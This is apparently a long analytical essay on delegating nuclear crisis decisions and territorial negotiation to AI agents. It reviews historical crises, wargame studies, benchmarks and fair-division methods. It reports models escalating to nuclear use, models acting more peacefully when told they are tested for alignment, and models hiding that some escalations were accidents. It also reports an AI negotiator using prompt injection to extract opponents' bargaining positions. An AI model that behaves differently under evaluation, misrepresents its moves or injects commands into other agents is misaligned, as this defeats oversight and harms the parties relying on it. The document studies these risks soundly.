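A delegate that only counted deaths would treat 2 million as twenty times worse than 100,000, an advantage over the people in the survey. That advantage depends on how the delegate learns its principal's values, since one that learned them from the principal's past choices would copy the numbing too. About seven in ten participants did not support the strike at either death toll. Many of them may have refused for reasons other than the number of deaths, and a delegate that weighs every cost against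 every benefit could lose that refusal. One researcher saw little sign of horror at nuclear war in what language models wrote during simulated crises. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar quoted in Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026), suspects that the problem goes beyond missing emotion and that the models may not understand stakes as people do.

### Kennedy and Khrushchev in October 1962

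In mid-October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and President Kennedy's advisers first discussed bombing them. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), the advisers raised many of the most dangerous American options in those early days and later dropped them. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which gave him and Khrushchev time to exchange letters.

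On 26 October Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long, anxious letter. He recalled the two wars he had lived through and compared the crisis to a knot in a rope that tightens as both sides pull. He offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. In a stiffer letter the next day, he also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy publicly accepted the terms of the first letter. That evening his brother Robert met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and privately promised that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within months. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on 28 October.

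Fear seems to have made both Kennedy and Khrushchev look hard for a way out of the Cuban missile crisis. But the deal they reached was an ordinary trade across two issues, and competent delegates might have found it in an hour. Strong feeling also pushed toward escalation, since Castro was urging Khrushchev to use nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded.

Personal contact had mixed effects too. The two leaders had met in Vienna the year before, and by most accounts Khrushchev came away thinking that Kennedy was weak. But on 27 October, Dobrynin cabled Moscow that he had never seen Robert Kennedy so upset. Most people find it hard to fake visible distress in person, so Moscow could infer something about how close the Americans thought they were to war. An AI delegate can easily write a distressed message, so its rival would have no reason to believe it.

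Luck mattered as well. On 27 October a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow and killed the pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed days earlier to bomb the site responsible if this happened, but Kennedy held off. The same day the US Navy dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Delegates with tight control of their forces might well have prevented both incidents. It is much harder to say whether a delegate would have set aside the agreed retaliation, as Kennedy did.

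### Stanislav Petrov in September 1983

Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that Stanislav Petrov is the usual example of why a human should stay in charge. Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983 when its computers reported one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

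Petrov later spoke of a gut feeling and put his confidence at about fifty-fifty. He also explained that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles, that the satellite system was new and he did not trust it, and that ground radar showed nothing. These are good reasons, and a delegate could have used them with more confidence than he did.

Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given night was one in a million, and a false alarm like this one occurred once in a thousand nights. Then about 999 of every 1,000 such alarms would be false, even if the system never missed a real attack. If only one real attack in a hundred would open with five missiles, the chance that this alarm was real falls to about one in 100,000.

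The result depends on the starting estimate. Soviet leaders in 1983 took the possibility of a surprise attack very seriously. A delegate that adopted their view and started from a 1% chance of an attack would have raised its estimate to about 9%, even after allowing for the small number of missiles. Nobody can check the starting estimate against experience, because no such attack has ever happened.

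So Petrov probably reached his judgement that night mainly by reasoning, though it was also lucky that he was the one on duty. He had an engineer's training, and he later said that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders. Reporting an attack might not have led to a launch anyway, since his superiors could also have looked at the radar. Human judgement in the same armed forces had failed badly less than four weeks earlier, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and killed all 269 people on board.

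### Biases in systems trained on human text

AI systems learn largely from what people have written, so they could pick up human biases without having human feelings. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, argues that such systems often magnify human bias. But the evidence McDermott cites concerns sexist content, so we can infer little from it about how a system would judge a military rival.

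Tests of decision-making are more relevant. In *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar* (2025), Yang Chen and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, standard tests for 18 human biases. The models showed humanlike biases in almost half of the experiments. GPT-4, the newer model, did better on problems with a definite mathematical answer but showed more bias on questions of preference. This pattern is worrying for crisis decisions, which depend heavily on preferences about risk and loss.

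Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, also in 2025, found that language models faced with moral dilemmas favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Human text alone does not explain these biases, which probably came from the extra training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. A preference for inaction might keep the peace in many crises, but it would be harmful if peace required a prompt concession. The models in both papers are now several generations old, so the results show that training can preserve or create such biases, but not how biased current systems are.

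Better training should remove some of these errors, though perhaps not the ones that matter most in a crisis. McDermott notes that weather forecasters predict rain well because they make frequent forecasts and soon learn whether they were right. A delegate could practise in the same way on questions that resolve quickly, such as whether a rival will hold a military exercise next week, but not on nuclear crises.

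### Errors that come with the machine

Slovic and Lin focus mainly on leaders who still decide for themselves but rely on AI for information. They argue that AI can make human blind spots worse even when its output is accurate, by sending leaders more warnings and reports than they can absorb. In their example, an AI system correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official reads the movement as possible preparation for an attack. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, warns that AI may present leaders' own assumptions to them as objective analysis. Leaders advised by AI may be the most important case in practice, since AI Frontiers argues that no leader would give up the decision to use nuclear weapons.

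AI advice also makes people less willing to admit ignorance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using questions chosen so that the AI's answer was wrong. People with access to the AI almost never declined to answer. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes reduced the effect but did not remove it.

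An incident in spring 2026 shows how such an error can lead to a crisis. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship, and military planes were in the air before anyone discovered that the report was false. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, blames the model for nearly misleading the United States into a war. But CNN, which broke the story, did not establish exactly how the analyst had used AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, points out that bad analysts have always failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the information came from.

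Full delegation would remove the overloaded official and the trusting analyst from the chain, along with exhaustion, panic and the tendency under stress to seize on the first plan suggested. A delegate would still inherit its principal's false beliefs about the rival, unless it had both the evidence to correct them and permission to act on the correction.

Delegation would also make errors more uniform. Another officer in Petrov's place might have made a different decision, but a delegate would apply the same judgement on every shift. It would either recognise sunlight on clouds every time or mistake it for a missile launch every time. A rival that learned which signals misled the delegate could produce them on purpose.

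## How language models behave in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to study machine judgement in crises by having language models play the leaders of rival states. These games are the closest thing to direct evidence of how AI delegates would act, although the models are general-purpose assistants and the stakes are not real.

Two studies from 2024 started this line of work. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of countries in a simulated world with cyberattacks and invasions. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), every model showed statistically significant escalation at the start. Peaceful moves still outnumbered escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear moves were rare, but most of the models made a few. Max Lamparth and colleagues put models and 214 national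 security experts through a simulated US–China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices varied greatly when the scenario changed.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The most detailed experiment so far is in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

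On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which could differ from the signal if the model was bluffing. Both sides moved at the same time, picking from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital. Payne gave each option a score that the models could not see. Returning to pre-crisis positions scored 0, announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration scored 125, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target scored 450, and all-out nuclear war scored 1,000.

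At least one side made nuclear signals in every game. The table shows how often each model reached the main thresholds in its 14 appearances (a game against itself counts as two).

| Model | Nuclear signals (125 or more) | Tactical nuclear level (450 or more) | Strategic threat (850 or more) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
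| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games, the tournament's best-known figure, and that both sides made nuclear signals in the same share. The 95% rate for nuclear use is higher than any single model's rate because a game counts if either player uses the weapons. It probably overstates actual use somewhat, because it includes every move scored 450 or above, and two of those options, at 850 and 950, are threats to destroy cities rather than strikes. The only game that stayed below 450 was GPT-5.2 against itself, which ran for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals.

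Deadlines greatly changed the results. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve ended after 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at that point won. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 lost all four matches against other models and reached the tactical level in one of six appearances. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight and won six. Claude won all six of its open-ended matches but only two of six with a deadline, partly because it had learned to predict restraint from GPT-5.2.

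Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because the games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios. In one, losing meant the destruction of the player's government. In another, whoever struck first would probably survive. Still, a model that looks safe in a slow crisis can evidently behave very differently in a fast one, and a government that tested its delegate only in slow crises would miss this.

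### Credibility and accidents

Payne reports that high mutual credibility sped up conflict. When Claude played itself, each copy found the other highly credible, yet they used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and the game ended by turn 7. One would instead expect fewer wars when each side can believe what the other says, since private information would do less harm.

This finding rests on only three games, and their results are mixed. The two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, and they played the most peaceful game of the tournament. The two copies of Gemini rated each other's credibility as low and crossed the nuclear threshold on turn 1.

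Each copy of Claude may have predicted that the other would carry out its threats, which would give it good reason to act quickly. Credibility helps only if the rival's intentions are peaceful, and even then it can hurt the peaceful side. In the open-ended games, for example, GPT-5.2's opponents predicted that it would show restraint and took its territory.

Opponents usually didn't back down after threats either. They de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level moves for which Payne could observe a reply. There is no matching figure for how often opponents backed down without being threatened, so the tournament doesn't show whether threats made them more or less likely to do so.

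Payne also built accidents into the game. Every nuclear-level move had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that made the move knew the escalation was unintended. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars resulted from accidents. In one, it had chosen several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident turned them into an attack on cities.

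The game prompted models to consider explaining their accidents, but none told its opponent that a move had been a mistake. Opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. Payne compares this to the human habit of blaming a rival's character rather than its circumstances, but the opponents' suspicion may have been reasonable. In 70% of its escalations to the middle of the scale, Claude deliberately went further than it had announced. Sudden jumps were therefore often intentional, and any player could have falsely claimed an accident without penalty. Delegates would need a way to prove that a move was unintended, which the game did not provide.

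### Why no model made a concession

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. No model chose any of them in the tournament, even when losing badly. The most accommodating move any model chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne finds the lack of concessions alarming and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in.

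The scoring could explain at least part of it more simply. Territory moved towards whichever side chose the higher option, in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a lead of 5 points won the game outright. Nuclear strikes weakened both armies, but civilian deaths and ruined cities did not count against the winner. In Fearon's model, the bargaining range is as wide as the two sides' combined cost of war. Here that cost had almost no effect on who won, so the two sides had almost nothing to gain by compromising. The models could not see the formula, but they could see the territory balance, which GPT-5.2 described in one game as "the only victory metric".

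The players also had no way to make a deal. A model could announce that it would pull back, but it could not make its withdrawal conditional on the rival's, so a concession secured nothing in return.

### Training text or objectives

There are two main explanations for why models escalate in these games. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute it to the training data. The classic works of nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, while little has been written on how to end a nuclear war or tolerate a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Most of the doubts that officials express in private never reach the training data.

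League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect instead that escalation comes from the objectives models are given. They ran a game in which two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute, and the models set their own aims. The crisis ended without war, though with some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, they gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game went nuclear.

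League and Dawson caution that this proves little, because they ran each version only a few times. Their game, unlike Payne's, also let players describe any move they liked, and they don't know whether this freedom or the lack of set goals explains the earlier restraint.

Other experiments give some support to both sides. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) had nine models advise a fictional state whose leaders expected to win. Only that state had nuclear weapons, so it could launch without fear of retaliation. In one scenario it was already certain to win, which made a launch pointless except to remove all doubt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when an English prompt told it to reason in English, but in 37% when the same prompt told it to reason in Japanese.

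The objective was identical in both cases, so the difference must have come from something the model associates with each language. Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses on their victims, and the model mentioned moral costs more often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. But French prompts also reduced Sonnet's launches in this scenario, so Japan's history can't be the only explanation. Several other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in nearly every run regardless of language, and an order to win and a guarantee of impunity seem to have been enough to lead them to do so.

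Models have default priorities even when nobody tells them to win. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to decide whether to invade in 640 variations of five scenarios. Its support for invading averaged about 35 out of 100. Good odds of victory and strong support at home each raised the score by more than 20 points, while heavy casualties, economic damage and international condemnation each lowered it by roughly 10 points or less. Newer models may weigh these factors differently, but an instruction to win would reinforce this model's existing tendency to give more weight to the odds of victory than to the harmful consequences of invading.

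If a delegate escalates because of the text it was trained on, the escalation is an error of judgement that no principal would want, and better training could remove it without making the delegate less loyal. But if it escalates because of the objectives it was given, it is doing what its principal asked, and making it more loyal won't prevent the escalation.

The border dispute shows how a delegate's objective can reduce the range of acceptable deals. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 suits both sides. If A orders its delegate to get as much land as possible, and the delegate counts only lost land as a loss, it will refuse any share below 0.6, which eliminates half the range. If B gives its delegate the same order, the only split both delegates will accept gives A exactly 0.6.

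These delegates are not completely faithful by the definition used here, because both governments surely also want their soldiers to live. A good delegate would work this out or ask. But a government that states its aim as victory and rewards its delegate for victories in training may well get a delegate that has learned only that aim.

The same pressure could remove existing restraint. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 held back in open-ended games, even while it lost territory, because human raters had rewarded cautious answers during its training. A government that wanted to keep its territory would see that restraint as a defect and try to correct it.

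### Asking the same question five times

CSIS and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark of single decisions rather than whole games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state had to choose among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

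The models chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Almost all of these were threats. Actual nuclear use made up less than 2% of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

The gap between this result and Payne's 95% is smaller than it seems, because each game involves many chances to use nuclear weapons. An average game in the tournament lasted about 16 turns, so the two players together made about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of such games would include at least one use. A low rate on single questions is therefore much less reassuring for a delegate that must decide again every day of a long crisis. The rest of the gap presumably comes from factors that single questions leave out, such as a rival that retaliates and a score to win.

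Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, shuffling the options each time. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. So a delegate built on one of these models would not reliably apply the same judgement each time, at least at the test's settings, which allow some randomness. Its principal could not be sure what it would do, and neither could a rival judging how far it could safely push.

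The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. On average, the models chose nuclear options 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States, in otherwise identical situations. The gap might reflect bias or real differences in doctrine, and Jensen and colleagues do not claim to know which. Sentences stressing a threat to the state's survival and raising the possibility of a nuclear strike had less effect, significantly increasing the rate of nuclear options in three of the eight models, by about 8 percentage points at most.

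Models that showed restraint in a crisis did not always cooperate elsewhere. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it rejected arms-control agreements more often than most. Some of these refusals probably occurred because the format allowed only a yes or a no. When the researchers added a "none of the above" option to a sample of the arms-control questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) recommends this check for missing options, which also applies to Payne's menu.

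### More players, a known end and messages

Much simpler games make it easier to see which features of a crisis matter. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran 320 games with four models, 80 in each of four versions of the game. In every period, each player either attacked or did nothing, and the first attack ended the game. From best to worst for a player, the outcomes were attacking a peaceful rival, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing.

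| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two players, exactly ten periods | 100% |
| Two players, unknown length, with messages | 42.5% |

Theory predicts this result for games of known length. In the tenth and last period, the players have no future to protect, so each does better by attacking. Both can foresee this, so they have nothing to protect in the ninth period either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Several models wrote out this argument before they attacked, and 60 of the 80 games ended in the first period. People often know the argument too but don't always act on it. In this setting, a delegate that reasons well and expects its rival to do the same may be more dangerous than one that doesn't think as far ahead.

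The rise in war with three players is partly due to the extra player who might attack. But Anthropic's Sonnet model, which never went to war in the two-player game of unknown length, did so in 30% of the three-player games. The models also differed greatly. Across all four versions of the game, GPT-5 ended up at war in 96.3% of its games and Sonnet in 32.5%.

There were fewer wars when players could send messages, but the whole reduction came before anyone had read one. Nearly all the wars began in the first period, and players could read each other's messages only from the next period onwards. There were 51 first-period wars without messages and 33 with them. Perhaps the models held back because they expected to be able to talk, or perhaps the mention of messages made the game sound more cooperative. Either way, the drop in wars is not evidence that the content of the messages persuaded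 anyone.

Later messages sometimes contained sensible ideas. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that a player who wanted to end the peace should announce it a turn in advance. This would have removed the fear of surprise, but nothing bound either player to keep such a promise.

### Missing comparisons

None of this shows whether models are more warlike than people, because hardly anyone has put both through the same crisis. Payne's tournament had no human players, and Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers. Real history is a poor substitute for testing people in the same simulation. Leaders have used no nuclear weapons since 1945, but they faced real consequences, and League and Dawson point out that wargames also encourage human players to act more than they would in reality. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, a study built around a dispute over Greenland, has the same problem because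 it compares models' choices with the record of territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015.

Lamparth and colleagues' comparison with experts is the best available, but its models are now old. In a more recent comparison, *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options that groups of business-school students had used in four crisis simulations. The models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so choosing at random would have matched the students about as often as the models did in the second round.

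Both the models and the students chose more severe actions as the simulations went on, though the students escalated more moderately than some of the models. Because only one group of students played each role, we can't tell how much a second group's choices would have differed. The students were also not officials. A proper test would give many teams of experienced officials and many runs of current models the same briefing, options and rival.

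Real stakes are harder to reproduce in a simulation. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average score was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the models were told in one added sentence that they were "tested for alignment with human values". All 20 models' scores fell. The chance of success was the strongest influence on 17 of the models without the added sentence, while civilian casualties were the strongest influence on 12 with it.

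A model that recognises a wargame as a safety test may therefore look more peaceful than it would be in use. A model could also look more aggressive than it would be in use if it treats the crisis as a game in which nuclear war means nothing. Touchent presented the launch decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly. A real crisis is neither a test nor a game, and nobody knows whether a delegate's behaviour in one would be closer to its behaviour in a test or in a game.

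The experiments also gave the models no principal to consult. The models played leaders, so the games can't show how often a delegate would ask its government before a nuclear strike or how often the government would tell it to hold back.

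## Cheap negotiation and the division of contested stakes

The models in Payne's tournament could threaten, bluff and attack, but they had no way to make a deal. Real delegates could make deals at very little cost. In 2022 Walmart began using software from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, *Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025).

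Governments have a similar shortage of negotiators. A and B probably disagree about much more than a strip of land, but their envoys can discuss only a few issues at a time. Ten open issues with five possible settlements each allow nearly ten million different packages. Human envoys might consider a few dozen of them, while AI delegates could score them all.

Delegates could also write more clauses that depend on future events. Suppose A expects the river they share to run low one year in five, and B expects three years in five. B can accept less water in normal years in return for more in dry ones, and both will expect to gain. They can't use a clause like this for their disagreement about who would win a war, because only a war would show which of them was right.

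AI delegates could meet every hour to adjust agreements as circumstances changed, instead of relying on rare summits. In July 2000, President Clinton, the Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak and the Palestinian leader Yasir Arafat spent fourteen days at Camp David without reaching a deal (Rosenberg 2012, *Why Camp David II Failed*). If A's chance of winning a war rises slowly from 0.5 to 0.8, and fighting would lose it the equivalent of 0.1 of the stakes, then A would do better by fighting than by keeping a fixed share of 0.5 once its chance passes 0.6. Regular revision would let A's share rise with its strength.

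This doesn't help if B can foresee the whole decline. In Powell's version of the model, war destroys a fraction of the prize, say a fifth. B can then expect 0.4 of the prize from fighting now. After the shift, A could insist on 0.64, leaving B with 0.36. A patient B would rather fight at once, even if A promised to take the land in a hundred small steps.

### Three issues and a hundred points

Linking issues helps because rivals rarely value them in the same proportions. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor's *adjusted winner* procedure uses these differences. Each side divides 100 points among the issues according to how much it values them. Suppose A and B dispute a border strip, a river and a port.

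| Issue | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|
| Border strip | 50 | 30 |
| River water | 30 | 20 |
| Port | 20 | 50 |

*The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) describes the procedure's two phases. First, each issue goes to the side that gave it more points. A gets the strip and the water, worth 80 points to A, and B gets the port, worth 50 to B. Then A, which is ahead, hands over parts of what it won until the totals match. It starts with the issue where the ratio of its points to B's is smallest, which is the water (30 to 20, compared with 50 to 30 for the strip). When A has given up 60% of the water, each side has 62 points.

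Splitting every issue equally would have given each side 50 points. If both sides report honestly, adjusted winner always gives each at least 50 points by its own valuation, and no other settlement is better for one side without being worse for the other. Adjusted winner also divides at most one issue.

The extra points can prevent a war. The rivals in the earlier example were both too optimistic, with A putting its chance of winning at 0.75 and B putting A's chance at 0.5. If the winner of a war takes all three issues and each side loses 10 points by fighting, A needs at least 65 points to accept a deal and B needs at least 40. Dividing each issue in the same proportion can't satisfy both, because it gives them only 100 points to share. But if A takes the strip and 60% of the water, and B takes the rest, A gets 68 points and B gets 58. Both prefer this to war, though neither has become less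 optimistic.

Adjusted winner would not have produced that deal. The procedure does not factor in who would win a war, so it would have given A 62 points, which A would have refused. Delegates would have to adjust its division in favour of the side more likely to win.

Brams and Togman (1996), in *Camp David*, used the 1978 agreement between Egypt and Israel to show how adjusted winner could have worked. According to Pacific Standard, Brams thought the result would have been much the same but the process would have been less driven by crises. Someone must still decide what counts as an issue. When Massoud (2000) applied the procedure to Israel and the Palestinians in *Fair Division, Adjusted Winner Procedure (AW), and the Israeli-Palestinian Conflict*, one such choice was whether to treat security and borders separately.

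A side that knows its rival's points can also cheat. If B learns what A will report, it can falsely report 48 points for the strip, 31 for the water and 21 for the port. B then wins both the water and the port, and has to hand back only about 3% of the water. By its true values B ends up with about 69 points, while A gets 51. But this works only if B's information is accurate. If A actually gives 45 points to the strip and 25 to the port, B's false report loses it the port and leaves it with 32 points, instead of the 60 it would have got by reporting honestly.

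Delegates that are good at spying would therefore have both the motive and the means to lie. The damage is limited because A gets at least 50 points if it reports honestly, whatever B does. Aziz and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable rule for breaking ties, two strategic players can reach an equilibrium that preserves at least three quarters of the combined value.

### Stakes that cannot be cut

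Adjusted winner may require dividing an issue, and the parties can't choose which one. If it is a shrine, they need another method. One side can keep the shrine and pay the other, or the two can use it at different hours, hold it in alternate years, or draw lots for it. With enough ingenuity, rivals can share almost anything in one of these ways.

Powell objects that an agreement to share does not bind anyone. If B loses the draw described earlier, in which A has a 0.6 chance of winning a holy site, B does better to fight, because a war is still worth 0.3 to B. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court afterwards.

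Repeating the draw every year gives the loser less reason to fight. Suppose one year's use of the site is worth a twentieth of its total value. If B loses this year's draw, it can still expect 0.4 of the remaining 0.95, or 0.38, which is better than war. If A wins, it has reason to allow the next draw, because B would fight if it refused, and A would get 0.5 instead of the roughly 0.6 it can expect from continuing. Easy negotiation makes yearly draws practical, but they fail if holding the site for a year makes A much stronger in a war.

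Random devices work even better when nobody gains by cheating. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Giving each agent a different number raised the average from 6.00 jobs to 7.25 with one model and from 5.04 to 7.25 with another. A third model did not change its choices. Giving all nine agents the same number helped much less or did harm.

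### Jerusalem

The Jerusalem compound that Jews call the Temple Mount and Muslims call the Haram al-Sharif is about the hardest test for any method of division. In *To Halve and to Hold*, Hassner (2003) argues that sacred sites, unlike other land, are indivisible because of how believers experience them. Hassner later concluded that religious groups can share only the sites that matter least to them. Breger (2021) writes in *Mine, Mine, All Mine* that for many people on both sides in Jerusalem, anything less than absolute control amounts to having nothing.

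Yet the two sides have shared the compound to some extent for decades. Israel captured it in 1967 but left its daily administration to Muslim authorities, while leading rabbis told Jews not to enter. Hassner's *War on Sacred Grounds* counts that settlement as a successful compromise. It divided the use of the site and left ownership unresolved. King Hussein of Jordan took a similar approach in 1994, when he told the US Congress that sovereignty over Jerusalem's holy places belonged to God alone.

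Larger sacred territories are easier to divide than holy sites such as temples. Sosis, in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, points out that a temple has clear boundaries, while believers' idea of a holy land may differ greatly from the land on the map. Israeli governments had called Gaza eternally part of Israel since 1972, but Israel removed its settlements there in 2005.

Goddard's *Uncommon Ground* (2006) finds that politicians choose justifications for their claims to gain an advantage, and can then become locked into positions that leave no room for compromise. A delegate very good at rallying its own public behind a claim could make that claim harder to settle.

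*Sacred values* are commitments that people refuse to trade for material benefits. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested how people respond when they are offered such a trade. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Everyone opposed the proposed compromises, but some said that no benefit to their people could ever justify them. These "moral absolutists" made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and over 80% of the refugees.

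Each person read one of three versions of a peace deal. In one experiment, the first version would require settlers to give up 99% of the West Bank. The second added a billion dollars a year from the United States for a century. In the third, instead of the money, the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

Material benefits made the deals more acceptable to people who were not absolutists, but made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. A symbolic sacrifice by the other side made absolutists less angry and less supportive of violence. Among absolutist students, it roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. The survey measured reactions to hypothetical deals, so it doesn't establish what people would do if their government signed one.

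The survey suggests that offering to trade a shrine for money does harm in itself, whether or not the principal has a hidden price. A delegate might infer such a price from its principal's budget, since no government spends without limit to defend a shrine. But a delegate that kept proposing such trades would misread its principal even if its estimate of the price were correct. Adjusted winner would also help little if both sides put nearly all their points on the holy site, because it would then divide the site roughly in half.

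A faithful delegate should therefore leave such a trade to its principal, but it can still look for a sacrifice that the other side could make in return. In 2006 Ghazi Hamad, a spokesman for the Hamas-led Palestinian government, said that talks on the right of return could follow an Israeli apology for 1948. A delegate can search for exchanges like this with little effort, but an apology might lose much of its value if a delegate made it one of a thousand trial offers.

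The principal may also be a group whose members disagree. Slightly more than half of the settlers did not rule out giving up land in some circumstances, while the rest ruled it out entirely. A government that represents both groups has to decide whose position counts, and a faithful delegate can't make that decision for it.

### AI negotiators so far

Experiments with AI negotiators have mostly concerned purchases, rents and salaries. Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations. All the agents used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Agents told to be warm reached deals more often but got worse terms when they did. Dominant agents got better terms but created less value for the two sides combined. In a dispute where failing to agree could mean war, reaching agreement more often probably matters more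 than getting better terms.

The best all-round agent, which prepared carefully before negotiating, reached agreement 81% of the time and ranked near the top for both the value it created and its opponents' satisfaction. The agent that claimed the most value for itself used *prompt injection*, which means hiding commands in a message to another AI system, to get opponents to reveal their bargaining positions. Newer models may resist that attack, but a state that opens a permanent channel to a rival's delegate lets the rival keep trying other attacks.

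Stronger models do not always take more from weaker ones. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger models negotiating prices won bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers. But *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which studied supply contracts with private information, found that a more capable buyer did not necessarily gain more, and that capability led to more balanced deals. The results may differ because one side's gain in the price negotiations was always the other's loss.

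An unequal deal need not cause a war if it stays within the bargaining range, but the risk rises when a strong negotiator pushes a weak one close to the edge of that range. If B would concede up to 70% of the land to avoid a war, a slight misjudgment of B is more likely to cause one when A demands 69% than when it demands 60%.

Rivals' delegates may also come from different developers. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that GPT-4o reached deals more often with other GPT models than with non-GPT models in four of five simulated markets. Two Gemini models did better with other Gemini models in all five. American and Chinese delegates might therefore reach fewer agreements than tests of one model against itself suggest. However, the models tested were old, and a shared style of negotiation may matter less for newer ones.

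*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what is lost when each user has a separate agent that can message the others, instead of one agent serving everybody. The users shared a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar or a group booking. They were not enemies, and their requests left room for compromise. The table gives results for two Claude models. The first two rows show the share of the best possible value that was achieved, and the third shows how often an urgent patient both got an appointment in time and had the clinic rebook whoever lost their slot.

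| Setting | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, one shared agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one shared agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
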